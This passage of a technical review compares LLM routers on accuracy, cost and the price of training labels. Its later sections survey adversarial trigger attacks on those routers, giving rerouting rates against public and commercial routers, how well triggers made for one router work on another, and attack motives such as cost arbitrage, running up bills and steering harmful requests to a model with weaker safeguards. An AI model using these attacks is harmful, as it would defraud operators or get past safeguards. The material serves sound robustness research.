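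A hundred problems is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a large advantage. If the problems were split at random, 50 to each model, the score would have a standard deviation of between 2.5 and 3.6 points, depending on how many problems only Mixtral solved. All four routers scored well within the variation expected from chance. A router that captured half of the possible gain would have scored about 47, at least three standard deviations above the average for random splits. Distinguishing a two-point gain from chance would take roughly 600 to 1,300 problems.

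Ong and colleagues built the routers around GPT-4 and Mixtral, but Zhang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o. This probably matters less than it seems, because the problems worth sending to a stronger model are mainly those that Mixtral fails, and Mixtral didn't change. However, both scores are low for these models on GSM8K, so the prompts or the marking may have been unusual. The result is good evidence that these four routers didn't help in this setting, but weaker evidence about similarity, classification and scoring in general.

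### LLMRouterBench

*LLMRouterBench*, from January 2026, is one of the largest comparisons so far. It includes about 391,000 scored answers from 33 models on 21 datasets, a total the abstract rounds up to over 400,000. It evaluates ten routing methods across two tests. One uses 20 small models of similar size on 15 datasets and ignores cost. The other uses 13 large models with very different prices on ten datasets.

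The table gives average accuracy on the small models, with each router's family judged by the number it computes.

| Method | Family | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 48.8 |
| RouterDC | scoring-based | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B for every query, the best single model | – | 68.0 |
| GraphRouter | scoring-based | 70.3 |
| EmbedLLM | scoring-based | 71.2 |
| MODEL-SAT | scoring-based | 71.9 |
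| Avengers | similarity-based | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset | – | 73.1 |
| Oracle | – | 91.6 |

Avengers, a cluster router with 64 clusters and no neural network to train, tied with MODEL-SAT, which has about 14 billion trainable parameters. Changing the embedding model shifted the scores of three of these routers by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The team considers this shift small, but it is about as large as the differences among the four best methods, so the order of those four means very little.

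None of the good methods beat a rule that picks the best model for each dataset. The team therefore concludes that routers may gain mostly from recognising broad domains, such as maths or code, and much less from telling individual queries apart.

On the 410 test queries that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, Avengers reached a correct answer 24.6% of the time and EmbedLLM 23.2%. These queries make up 11.9% of the test, so perfect choices on them would add at most nine points to Avengers' score, a little less than half of the gap. The abstract calls these model-recall failures the main cause of the remaining error, but the main text's "non-trivial portion" fits the numbers better.

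In the test with large models, the best single model was GPT-5, with an average accuracy of 66.0 for $125.60. Avengers-Pro, a version of the cluster router that takes cost into account, reached 68.6 at its best and could match GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money. The paper labels its costs as dollars per million tokens, but they add up to the team's bill for model calls, so they must be the dollars spent.

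A random mix of GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B is the natural baseline, because no other pair of single models gives more accuracy for the money. The table leaves out one of the ten datasets, a set of open-ended requests called Arena-Hard, because the marking on it must have differed between some of the methods. In its cheapest setting, GraphRouter had almost exactly the same cost and accuracy as Qwen3-235B on the other nine datasets, so it was evidently using that model for nearly everything. On Arena-Hard the two again had the same cost, but GraphRouter scored 85 and Qwen3-235B scored 74, and one model can't have earned both scores under the same marking.

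| Method | Family | Cost | Accuracy | Random mix at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers-Pro, low budget | similarity-based | $14 | 59.3 | 54.4 |
| Avengers-Pro, high budget | similarity-based | $83 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| HybridLLM | classification-based | $18 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
| MF router | scoring-based | $103 | 66.2 | 64.0 |
| GraphRouter, balanced setting | scoring-based | $43 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
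| FrugalGPT | cascade | $59 | 56.9 | 59.3 |

GraphRouter and FrugalGPT did worse than choosing models at random would have at the same cost. The MF router did slightly better than GPT-5 alone, which scored 65.5 on these nine datasets, but that lead came entirely from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which Qwen3-235B beat GPT-5. On four of the other datasets, the MF router's accuracy matched GPT-5's to two decimal places, presumably because it sent every query to GPT-5.

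The table favours Avengers-Pro in two ways. Avengers-Pro could pick from all 13 models, while HybridLLM, the MF router and FrugalGPT had only GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B. Its team also tried 101 settings of the balance between quality and cost, while the MF router ran at a single threshold of 0.5. The comparison is therefore at least as strong evidence for having more models to choose from as it is for using clusters.

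OpenRouter's automatic router, the one commercial product in the test, averaged 49.7 on the nine datasets for which it has scores and cost $82. GPT-5, one of the models it could choose, averaged 65.6 on the same nine. Qwen3-235B averaged 57.6 for about $3. OpenRouter chose from its own list of models as of December 1, 2025, so the result may not describe its current router.

### The routing plateau

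Lu, Zhang and colleagues published a broader comparison in June 2026. They tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, each with six embedding models, and tuned all of them on the same validation queries. Four of the benchmarks already existed, and the fifth, Nine-by-30k, has about 31,000 queries from 57 datasets, all answered by the same nine models. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the routers when cost doesn't count.

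| Router | Family | RouterBench | Nine-by-30k | EmbedLLM | R2-Bench | SPROUT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooter | scoring-based | 80.38 | 68.38 | 67.51 | 82.12 | 86.64 | 77.01 |
| kNN | similarity-based | 80.39 | 68.36 | 67.16 | 82.08 | 86.78 | 76.95 |
| EquiRouter | scoring-based | 80.36 | 68.24 | 67.08 | 81.80 | 86.46 | 76.79 |
| K-means clusters | similarity-based | 80.35 | 68.38 | 66.67 | 81.87 | 86.64 | 76.78 |
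| RoRF | classification-based | 77.57 | 67.86 | 64.43 | 81.60 | 86.26 | 75.54 |
| IRT-Router | scoring-based | 77.49 | 66.49 | 52.06 | 81.04 | 84.78 | 72.37 |
| HybridLLM | classification-based | 71.67 | 60.46 | 46.87 | 73.99 | 77.62 | 66.12 |

The five best routers on each benchmark differed by 0.22 points on average, and none of the differences the team could test was statistically significant. Plain kNN ranked in the top three on every benchmark. Even the best combinations of router and embedding model scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The team calls this narrow band of scores the routing plateau.

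The two classifiers in the table look weak, but HybridLLM probably learned nothing in this set-up, so its result is poor evidence against classification. On each benchmark, its accuracy was identical with all six embedding models, as it would be if the router sent every query to the same LLM.

Something similar may explain why so many routers score almost the same on RouterBench. Several routers scored exactly 80.27 with more than one embedding model. If that is GPT-4's own score, which would fit the paper's figures for the oracle, then the best router improved on GPT-4 by about a tenth of a point. Fifteen routers would then be within 0.23 points of each other mainly because nearly all of them almost always chose GPT-4.

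On other benchmarks, the routers made quite different choices but had similar accuracy. Some pairs disagreed on as many as 70% of queries. When two routers chose different models, usually both answers were right or both were wrong. In the remaining cases, each router was right almost equally often. Across all pairs, the typical difference in accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a "correctness-prediction bottleneck": a router has to predict which models will answer a particular query correctly, but it mostly learns which models are good in general. The researchers measured this by taking every pair of models where only one answered a query correctly and counting how often the router gave that model the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. On Nine-by-30k, kNN got 66.5%, and the eleven other routers got between 63.7% and 66.7%.

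Too little training data might also cause a plateau, so the researchers enlarged the training set from 23,000 queries to 302,000 and retrained eight routers. Average accuracy rose by 0.47 points with more data alone, and by 0.42 when they instead fine-tuned the embedding model along with the router. Combining both changes with a larger embedding model raised the average by 1.24 points to 69.38. Plain kNN also reached 69.38 with the same data and larger embedding model, but without fine-tuning. More data helps, but it doesn't give the complicated designs an advantage, and the eight routers were still about 13 points below the oracle.

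The team suggests giving routers some evidence of how a model is handling the query, such as the beginning of its answer. That would make routing more like a cascade and add some of a cascade's extra cost and delay.

The designs' results differ slightly when cost is included. With equal weight on accuracy and cost, kNN or K-means had the best combined score on four of the five benchmarks, beating the best learned router by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and Zooter led on the fifth, Nine-by-30k. Averaging over past queries isn't always an advantage, since Avengers-Pro, which also uses clusters and did best in *LLMRouterBench*, was in the lower half on four of the five. How a router puts accuracy and cost on one scale probably matters more here than which design it uses.

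### How much of the gap could a router close?

The gap between a router and the oracle overstates the room for improvement, because the oracle also gets credit for lucky guesses. If 20 models guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) that at least one is right and the oracle counts the question as solvable. In *LLMRouterBench*, the best of the 20 small models scored 59 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, and the oracle scored 97. Much of that difference is probably luck, which no router could learn to predict.

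Lu, Zhang and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by having all nine models answer each test query of Nine-by-30k ten more times. When they counted a model as correct only if most of its ten answers were correct, the oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%. This rules out guesses that change between attempts, but not those of a model that picks option B whenever it is unsure, since that model will be right every time on questions whose answer is B. The true ceiling is therefore lower than the oracle's accuracy, but neither study measures the difference.

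On easy queries, which at least half of the models answered correctly, the best router scored 2.8 to 5.7 points below the oracle, so better routing could add little.

### Rankings that change with the task

Feng and colleagues, whose LLMRouter library supplied the nearest-neighbour scores described earlier, published their own comparison of routers in August 2026. It covers general text questions, long conversations, images, video and time series, and the routers choose among 18 open models. They also let 15 people use the system through Slack, a workplace chat service, and measured how often each router's choice matched the model the user preferred.

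| Router | Family | General text | Average of seven tests | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRouter | scoring-based | 80.5 | 45.5 | 67% |
| Support vector machine | classification-based | 74.2 | 45.1 | 77% |
| Elo rating | ignores the query | 64.2 | 44.7 | 82% |
| kNN | similarity-based | 71.4 | 41.3 | 60% |
| Largest model for every query | – | 70.3 | 38.7 | 42% |
| MF | scoring-based | 67.2 | 38.7 | 52% |
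| RouterDC | scoring-based | 80.6 | 36.3 | 65% |

According to the abstract, learned routers did 14.6% better than the strongest fixed model. That figure matches RouterDC's lead over the largest model on general text alone, and RouterDC scored below the largest model on the overall average. The largest model was also a weak baseline. The Elo router ranks models by their overall record and, by the paper's description, ignores the query, so it is close to picking the best single model from past results. It finished within a point of GraphRouter overall and ahead of kNN, MF and RouterDC. With real users, only a router that learns each person's preferences beat it, by less than one point.

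Some of these differences are surely noise. The video scores are all multiples of one twenty-seventh, which suggests that the video test had 27 questions. Since that test counts for a seventh of the average, one question would be worth half a point of the overall score, almost as much as the difference between GraphRouter and the Elo router. The user test was also small, with 40 conversations, eight of which the team kept for testing.

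The ranking also depends on how much weight cost is given. On general text, RouterDC ranked first when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven when cost had the heaviest weight. On images, a small neural network rose from near the bottom to first place at cost weights of 0.4 or more. An operator who picks the top router from a published table without checking that the table weights cost as they do may get one of the worst routers for their purpose.

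### Topic in place of difficulty

A router may choose a model by a query's subject and ignore its difficulty, which average scores can hide. To look for this, Kassem and colleagues built the DSC (diverse, simple and categorised) benchmark, released in 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in 2026. The test depends on its simple questions, which a weak model can answer. On simple coding tasks, easy problems from the programming site LeetCode and simple arithmetic, the MF, BERT and causal-LLM routers sent between 92% and 100% of queries to the strong model. Two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock sent between 7% and 70%.

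The three routers behave almost identically, even though they compute different numbers with very different networks. The cause may therefore be their shared training data, mostly votes from Chatbot Arena and verdicts from a GPT-4 judge, rather than their designs. Any design trained on such data could learn the shortcut described earlier for the BERT router and send queries to the more expensive model just because they contain code. The Amazon routers can't show whether data or design is responsible, because they differ from the other three in data, candidate models, thresholds and perhaps design.

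*LLMRouterBench* suggests that Arena data isn't the whole cause either. Its MF router learned from benchmark results instead of votes, yet still seems to have sent whole datasets to GPT-5. Routers based on clusters, graphs and fine-tuned language models also did about as well as a rule that uses only the query's source dataset. Topic is probably the easiest useful signal for every design to find, and the training data then determines which topics seem to need an expensive model. To test this, someone would have to train all three designs on the same records twice, once with many easy coding questions on which the models tied and once without them.

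Part of the effect may come from the threshold. When Shafran and colleagues reused a threshold that had sent half of Chatbot Arena queries to the strong model, it sent about 98% of MMLU and GSM8K queries there. Nearly every benchmark question must therefore have had a higher predicted win rate than the typical Arena query. The shares that Kassem and colleagues measured also depend on the thresholds they chose. Higher thresholds would have sent fewer simple questions to the strong model, but wouldn't have made the routers better at telling simple questions from hard ones.

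A misplaced threshold can make a router look excellent. Suppose the strong model scores 58, the weak one scores 14, and a threshold meant to send 50% of queries to the strong model instead sends a random 98%. The router will score about 57, recovering 98% of the strong model's lead, but if a strong call costs 60 times as much as a weak one, it saves only 2% compared with always using the strong model. A report that gave only the quality and the intended split would hide this, so the test procedure has to record the router's actual cost. A sample of 1,000 queries from the same traffic is usually enough to set the threshold, since chance then moves the actual share by only about 1.6 points either way.

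### Whether the labels pay for themselves

Nearly all of these comparisons treat the training records as free, although each one means running a model and grading its answer. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, published in September, count the cost of these labels and calculate how many queries a router must handle before it has paid for them:

break-even number of queries = cost of the labels / saving per query

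*LLMRouterBench* gives enough figures to estimate how many queries a router must handle to recover the cost of its training labels. Collecting and judging answers from 13 models to 12,446 queries cost $2,772, so the 70% used for training cost about $1,940. Avengers-Pro at the high budget shown above was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 over all ten datasets and saved $38 on roughly 3,730 test queries, or about one cent per query. It would have to handle about 190,000 similar queries to recover the cost of its training labels, or about 270,000 if the test labels are included. The MF router saved less, about 0.4 cents per query, but it needs labels for only two models. Leaving out the cost of judging, it would break even after about 80,000 queries.

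A service with a million queries a day would recover either sum within hours. An internal tool with 500 queries a day would take more than a year to reach 190,000 queries, and the operator will probably have changed models by then.

Operators can often buy fewer labels. Lai, Bian and colleagues found that EmbedLLM reached 99% of its full accuracy with 30% of the labels, and kNN did so with 60%. Their own method, SaveRouter, sorts the training queries into groups and buys answers from only a few models for each query. It favours models that look strong in that group or that it has rarely tried there. To fill the gaps, it combines what it has observed with an estimate based on the model's results elsewhere and the difficulty of the group:

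estimated quality = (sum of observed scores + τ × prior estimate) / (number of observations + τ)

Suppose a model answered three of four queries in a group correctly, the prior estimate is 0.5 and τ is 4. The estimated quality is (3 + 4 × 0.5) / (4 + 4) = 0.625, halfway between the observed 0.75 and the prior. With 40 observations and the same success rate, the estimate would be 0.73. A small correction then adjusts the estimate for each query.

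On four benchmarks, SaveRouter used 33% to 41% of the available labels and matched or beat the quality of routers trained on all of them. It broke even after about a tenth to a half as many queries as the fastest conventional router. These are its developers' own results, so they need independent confirmation. However, the finding that accuracy levels off early fits the plateau that Lu, Zhang and colleagues observed when they multiplied their data by 13.

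How many labels to buy depends on how many queries the operator expects before a new model or a price change makes the labels out of date. Suppose full labels cost $2,000 and produce a router that saves one cent per query, while 40% of the labels cost $800 and produce one that saves 0.8 cents. The router with fewer labels breaks even after 100,000 queries instead of 200,000. At 600,000 queries the two routers have the same net savings, and beyond that the full set is worth more.

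## Testing the designs against queries written to mislead them

The comparisons so far used queries from people who didn't care which model answered. Someone who wants to influence the router's choice can add a trigger to a query, which is text that changes the model chosen but leaves the question intact.

One motive is to get the strong model at the weak model's price. Suppose a strong call costs an app 6 cents, a weak call costs it 0.1 cents, and it charges users 2 cents per query. If the router sends 10% of queries to the strong model, the average query costs 0.69 cents and the app makes a profit. If a user adds a trigger that sends every query to the strong model, the app loses 4 cents on each one. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage. The user benefits only if the trigger doesn't spoil the answer.

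Another attacker, perhaps a competitor, may just want to run up the app's bill. The damage depends on how much the router was saving. If a strong call costs 60 times as much as a weak one, an attack that sends every query to the strong model roughly doubles the bill for an operator who had been sending it half the queries. The bill rises almost ninefold for an operator who had been sending it a tenth.

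An attacker who wants to degrade answers instead pushes queries towards the weak model. Zhang and colleagues imagine one who intercepts other people's queries and adds the trigger before passing them on. The attacker could do cruder damage, such as changing the question, but users would be more likely to notice that than a somewhat worse answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that triggers can send some harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards, which is more likely to comply.

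### Rerouting rates

Both teams attacked the four RouteLLM routers, set to send about half the queries to the strong model, and averaged the results for each attack over ten triggers. The table gives the rerouting rate, which is the percentage of queries that a trigger moved to the model the attacker wanted, counting only queries the router had first sent to the other model. An attacker with full access knows the router's design and parameters, while one who can see the scores can read only its win rates. The full-access figures come from Shafran and colleagues, and the rest from Zhang and colleagues.

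| Router | To strong, full access, MT-Bench | To strong, full access, MMLU | To strong, full access, GSM8K | To strong, sight of scores, GSM8K | To strong, no access, GSM8K | To weak, sight of scores, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW | 100 | 90 | 98 | 89.6 | 79.4 | 71.4 |
| MF | 100 | 78 | 100 | 99.2 | 62.8 | 94.8 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 90.4 | 74.2 |
| Causal LLM | 73 | 95 | 94 | 85.8 | 41.0 | 10.4 |

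An attacker who can see the router's scores can move most queries to the strong model with any of the four routers. The differences between routers are harder to interpret. Shafran and colleagues describe their attack as full-access, but it uses only the router's scores, and Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack as a scores-only one. The scores-only and full-access columns for GSM8K are therefore two runs of one method. They differ by about 8 points for SW and for the causal-LLM router, so a gap of that size between two routers means little.

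The "no access" column probably overstates what a complete outsider could do, because Zhang and colleagues prepared those triggers using the same four routers they later attacked. An outsider would have to use other routers, which might respond differently.

More access to a router doesn't always make an attack more effective. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the causal-LLM router using its internal parameters, which rerouted 69.2% of the GSM8K queries, compared with 85.8% for the attack that used only scores. They attribute the lower rate to the triggers having been developed with open-ended questions rather than maths problems.

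These figures don't match the summary in the introduction to *RerouteGuard*, where Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 100% for the causal-LLM router on nearly all benchmarks. Their own table lists 85.8%, 69.2% and 41.0% for the three attacks on that router on GSM8K, where it was the hardest of the four routers to move to the strong model. The summary could still be accurate for the other two benchmarks, but Shafran and colleagues reached only 95% and 73% on those, so the table is safer to rely on.

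The triggers mislead the router far more than they disturb the model that answers. When Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one, triggers raised the average GSM8K score from 62–68, depending on the router, to 85–90. In a few answers, the model mentioned a jumble of characters but still addressed the question. Zhang and colleagues' triggers made the causal-LLM router send 92.9% of GSM8K problems to GPT-4o and the rest to Mixtral. The attacked router scored 54.9, the same as a random mix in those proportions would score without triggers, so arbitrage works, at least on questions like these.

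### How far a win rate has to move

A trigger sends a query to the strong model when it raises the query's win rate to the threshold or above. A router can therefore be vulnerable because triggers raise its win rates a lot or because its win rates are already close to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured the average change in win rate on GSM8K, in percentage points.

| Router | Shift, sight of scores | Rerouting rate | Shift, no access | Rerouting rate |
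|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW | 1.6 | 89.6% | 1.1 | 79.4% |
| MF | 86.8 | 99.2% | 17.8 | 62.8% |
| BERT | 27.8 | 98.6% | 17.5 | 90.4% |
| Causal LLM | 32.7 | 85.8% | 9.6 | 41.0% |

SW's win rates barely move, but its flat weights keep them so close together that a rise of 1.6 points takes most queries across the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.229, a query with a win rate of 0.218 would rise to 0.234 and go to the strong model. Shafran and colleagues also found in their own tests that the attack succeeded even though SW's score rose very little.

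MF is vulnerable for the opposite reason. The difference between its two scores is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so text that moves the embedding in the right direction raises that difference for almost any query. The formula for the win rate then turns a moderate rise in the difference into a large rise in the win rate. For example, if the win rate starts at 0.25, raising the difference by 3 brings it to 0.87, and lowering the difference by 3 brings it to 0.02. That drop would explain why MF is also the easiest of the four to push towards the weak model.

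However, the shift of 87 points can't be an average change in probability. On the same maths problems, triggers aimed at the weak model lowered MF's average win rate by 37 points. The average must then have started at 37% or more, so it could rise by at most 63 points. The figures may describe raw scores instead. The no-access figures don't have this problem, and they show the same contrast. SW rerouted more of its queries after a shift of 1.1 points than MF did after a shift of 17.8 points.

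Shafran and colleagues also tried adding random text that nobody had tuned to mislead a router.

| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SW | 97% | 49% | 58% |
| MF | 33% | 6% | 34% |
| BERT | 62% | 14% | 37% |
| Causal LLM | 38% | 68% | 41% |

The 97% for SW is a share of only about 14 queries, because SW had already sent 81% of the 72 MT-Bench questions to the strong model. But around half of SW's weak-model queries also moved to the strong model on the two larger benchmarks. A router this sensitive may well change its choice because of harmless text too, such as an email signature or a pasted error message. An operator can check by adding such text to a sample of queries and counting how many go to a different model.

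All these rates depend on splitting queries evenly between the models. Suppose a trigger raises MF's win rate on a query from 0.20 to 0.38, close to the average shift when the attacker has no access. The query then passes a threshold of 0.26, MF's median on GSM8K, but not the threshold of 0.5 that an operator with a smaller budget might use. A smaller budget would probably protect SW much less, because a threshold that only a tenth of its queries pass would still be just slightly above the median.

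### Pushing queries towards the weak model

Triggers meant to send queries to the weak model work less reliably. The table gives Shafran and colleagues' results with full access, and the share of queries that moved the wrong way, from the weak model to the strong one. Each cell lists results for MT-Bench, MMLU and GSM8K, in that order.

| Router | Moved to the weak model | Moved to the strong model instead |
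|---|---|---|
| SW | 24%, 9%, 48% | 0%, 8%, 4% |
| MF | 67%, 77%, 78% | 0%, 0%, 1% |
| BERT | 29%, 50%, 80% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Causal LLM | 1%, 5%, 4% | 24%, 55%, 21% |

The attack backfired on the causal-LLM router, and Zhang and colleagues got similar results. On MMLU, triggers meant to send more queries to the weak model cut its share from 50% to 32.5%. On GSM8K, the triggers moved 10.4% of the strong model's queries to the weak model, but nearly as many queries moved the other way, so the weak model's share rose by less than one percentage point.

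Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding a trigger makes a query look more complex, especially if the trigger contains rare words. That would help an attacker who wants the strong model and hinder one who wants the weak model. This explanation fits the causal-LLM router particularly well, because that router estimates how badly the weak model will do, and a question mixed with garbled text does look harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues also compared the router's internal representations of about 2,300 queries with and without triggers. Simple queries with triggers lay closer to complex queries than to simple ones. They judged this from a two-dimensional plot of data with thousands of dimensions, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

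On GSM8K, the no-access triggers, which are readable text, moved 29.8% of the causal-LLM router's queries to the weak model, almost three times as many as the garbled triggers did. This fits the explanation, because readable text should make a query seem less difficult than garbled text would.

Added text can also make a router less likely to choose the strong model. Shafran and colleagues tested four passages of ordinary English meant to get queries sent to the strong model. With MF, all four had the opposite effect. On GSM8K, they moved every query that MF had sent to the strong model to the weak one, and none the other way. The effect of added text depends on the kind of text and on what the router has learned to associate with it.

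The two teams' results agree less for attacks that push queries to the weak model than for attacks in the other direction. On GSM8K, Shafran and colleagues moved 48% of SW's queries to the weak model, while Zhang and colleagues moved 71.4%. For MF, the rates were 78% and 94.8%. Both teams found that MF is easy to redirect this way and the causal-LLM router is hard, but how well SW resists is uncertain.

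### Are routers without training safer?

Lin and colleagues conclude that training-free routers (only SW in their tests) are the most robust and routers built on deep networks the least. They base this partly on tests with triggers and partly on tests with poisoned training data, which the next section covers. The table compares their no-access rates with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of attack.

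| Router | Lin and colleagues' queries | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SW | 30.2% | 79.4% |
| MF | 37.4% | 62.8% |
| Causal LLM | 68.8% | 41.0% |

The order is exactly reversed. Shafran and colleagues' full-access results don't support SW either, since it did slightly worse than MF and the causal-LLM router on average across the three benchmarks.

Differences between the models can't explain the conflict, because these routers choose from the query alone. Shafran and colleagues mostly used Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model, while Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o. The pair of models affects the cost of an attack and the quality of the answers, but not the rerouting rate.

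The threshold is a more likely cause. Shafran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each router, near the middle of its own win rates. Lin and colleagues don't report their thresholds. If they used the same threshold for all three routers, the router whose win rates move least would look safest, even if its win rates were also the closest together.

Their figures fit this idea. Their triggers raised the average win rate by 14.9 points for SW, 24.3 for MF and 40.1 for the causal-LLM router. Adding these increases to the medians Zhang and colleagues found on MMLU shows the effect a shared threshold of 0.5 would have.

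| Router | Median win rate | Shift | Result | Passes a threshold of 0.5? | Passes its own median? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW | 0.224 | 0.149 | 0.373 | no | yes |
| MF | 0.245 | 0.243 | 0.488 | no, narrowly | yes |
| Causal LLM | 0.203 | 0.401 | 0.604 | yes | yes |

With the shared threshold, the routers rank in the same order as in Lin and colleagues' results. With a threshold at each router's median, a typical query moves to the strong model in all three. The medians come from different queries, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the choice of threshold alone could produce the disagreement.

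The studies also measure success differently. Lin and colleagues measure the share of queries labelled simple that go to the strong model with the trigger, including those that would have gone there without it. Suppose a router already sends 40% of simple queries to the strong model and a trigger moves a third of the rest there. The rerouting rate used by the other two teams is 33%, but Lin and colleagues' measure gives 60%. A router that often sends simple queries to the strong model without a trigger will therefore look easy to attack on their measure.

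It is also unclear how SW's average win rate could move by 14.9 points. The strongest triggers in Zhang and colleagues' tests moved it by 1.6 points, and SW's weights make a large shift very unlikely. Lin and colleagues filtered the Arena votes by model tier and added some of the GPT-4 verdicts, so the two studies may have tested versions of SW built from different records.

They tested only one deep-network router, the causal-LLM router, and left out BERT. The introduction gives a success rate of 72.77% for deep-network routers, while the results table gives 76.5% with full access and 68.8% without. They didn't run the full-access attack on SW or MF, so the 76.5% figure can't be used to compare the designs.

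Lin and colleagues attribute SW's robustness to its lack of learned parameters for an attacker to manipulate. That is a reasonable argument about tampering with training. But an attacker at query time changes only the query, so the attack's success depends on how the router responds to the new text. The present evidence doesn't justify choosing SW to resist triggers.

### Triggers made for another router

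An attacker who can't see a company's router can prepare triggers on a public one and hope they also work on the company's. Shafran and colleagues tested every pairing of the four routers. The table shows the rerouting rates on MMLU, with the full-access rates in bold.

| Router under attack | Trigger made for SW | Made for MF | Made for BERT | Made for causal LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW | **90%** | 82% | 64% | 53% |
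| MF | 66% | **78%** | 16% | 20% |
| BERT | 44% | 56% | **100%** | 46% |
| Causal LLM | 81% | 74% | 80% | **95%** |

Transferred triggers averaged 57% on MMLU and 73% on GSM8K. Triggers transferred well between SW and MF, perhaps because both start from a ready-made embedding of the query, while the BERT and causal-LLM routers learn their own representations. Triggers made for those two routers had little effect on MF.

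The router that best withstands transferred triggers evidently depends on the queries. Shafran and colleagues report that the causal-LLM router had the lowest transfer rates overall, and suggest that its complexity protects it. On MMLU, however, it was the most vulnerable of the four to triggers made for other routers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, BERT was the most vulnerable, with transfer rates above 86% whichever router the triggers came from. Triggers made for SW and MF worked well on every router except the causal-LLM router.

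Keeping a router secret therefore gives only partial protection. But triggers may transfer less well than these tests suggest, because the triggers may exploit something that all four routers learned from their shared training data. Commercial routers are a better test because other companies built them.

### Commercial routers

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried their 40 triggers, ten for each of the public routers, on commercial services. They used the 72 MT-Bench questions and had no information about the routers' internal scores.

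| Service and models | Sent to the stronger model before | Rerouting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unify, GPT-4o or Mixtral | 49% | 79–91% |
| Not Diamond, GPT-4o or Mixtral | 82% | 15–21% |
| Not Diamond, o1-mini or Mixtral | 54% | 13–16% |
| OpenRouter, its own list of three models | 4% | all or none, depending on the trigger |

Unify was about as easy to mislead as the public routers, and the triggers raised the cost of the 72 questions from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23. According to Shafran and colleagues, Unify scored quality with a neural network trained on public prompts with labels from a judging model. That makes it a scoring-based router with training data somewhat like that of the public routers, which may be why the triggers transferred well.

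The results for Not Diamond are weaker than the rates suggest. With GPT-4o as the strong model, only about 13 of the 72 questions had gone to Mixtral, so a rate of 21% means fewer than three moved to GPT-4o. With o1-mini, about 33 questions had gone to Mixtral, and the triggers moved about five of them to o1-mini. They also moved 3% to 6% of the other questions, or one or two, from o1-mini to Mixtral, so the net gain was about three questions. Shafran and colleagues call the attack "still effective" here, but an attacker would gain very little from it.

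Nine of the 40 triggers moved every question sent to OpenRouter from Llama-3-70b to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25. Others had no effect, including all ten made for BERT. Someone who could test the triggers in advance would need only one that worked. Shafran and colleagues couldn't explain the variation. A graded score would usually send some questions to GPT-4o and leave others with Llama-3-70b, so OpenRouter may have relied on a rule that particular triggers happened to satisfy.

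They also tried a fourth service, Martian, but left it out because it appeared to ignore the list of models they gave it.

In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also attacked OpenRouter, using a method that needs only the name of the model chosen for each query. They measured the share of queries that went to expensive models, which includes queries that would have gone there without the attack, so it isn't a rerouting rate.

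| Benchmark | No trigger | Earlier methods | Ordinary prompting phrase | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12% | 28–35% | 24% | 89% |
| GSM8K | 37% | 75–91% | 85% | 88% |
| MT-Bench | 32% | 68–76% | 76% | 79% |

Shafran et al. and Lin et al. developed the earlier methods. People commonly use the prompting phrase to get better answers, and nobody designed it to mislead routers.

The "no trigger" column is very unreliable. On GSM8K, the average was 37% with a spread of 53 points. Two runs would produce the averages and spreads on all three benchmarks if OpenRouter sent nothing to expensive models in one run and, in the other, sent them about 24% of queries on MMLU, 74% on GSM8K and 64% on MT-Bench. Compared with that second run, the new method would have gained 65 points on MMLU but only about 15 on GSM8K and MT-Bench. The ordinary phrase did almost as well on those two benchmarks,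 which also suggests that the true baseline was high. Only the MMLU result is clear evidence that an attacker could control OpenRouter's choice.

Tang and colleagues also tried triggers prepared on OpenRouter against GPT-5's automatic router and report that the triggers worked. OpenAI didn't show which model the router chose, so they could only infer success indirectly. OpenAI has since removed most of ChatGPT's automatic routing between models.

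### Does any family resist better?

*RerouteGuard* treats MF as a classifier, but MF outputs a score for each model. The table therefore shows each family's average rerouting rate twice, once with MF grouped as classification-based and once as scoring-based, to check whether the grouping matters. SW is the only similarity-based router in both groupings.

| Test | SW | Classification: BERT | Scoring: MF and causal LLM | Classification: BERT and MF | Scoring: causal LLM |
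|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To strong, full access, three benchmarks | 96.0 | 100 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| To strong, sight of scores | 89.6 | 98.6 | 92.5 | 98.9 | 85.8 |
| To strong, no access | 79.4 | 90.4 | 51.9 | 76.6 | 41.0 |
| To weak, sight of scores | 71.4 | 74.2 | 52.6 | 84.5 | 10.4 |

Moving MF from the scoring-based family to the classification-based family changes the order in two of the four tests. When the attacker can see the scores, the most robust family changes from similarity-based to scoring-based. When the attacker has no access, the most vulnerable family changes from classification-based to similarity-based.

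Scoring-based routers do best in most of the table, but only because of the causal-LLM router. In the last row, the 52.6% for scoring is the average of two very different rates, 94.8% for MF and 10.4% for the causal-LLM router. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the causal-LLM router had the highest rate, which would make scoring the weakest family under either grouping.

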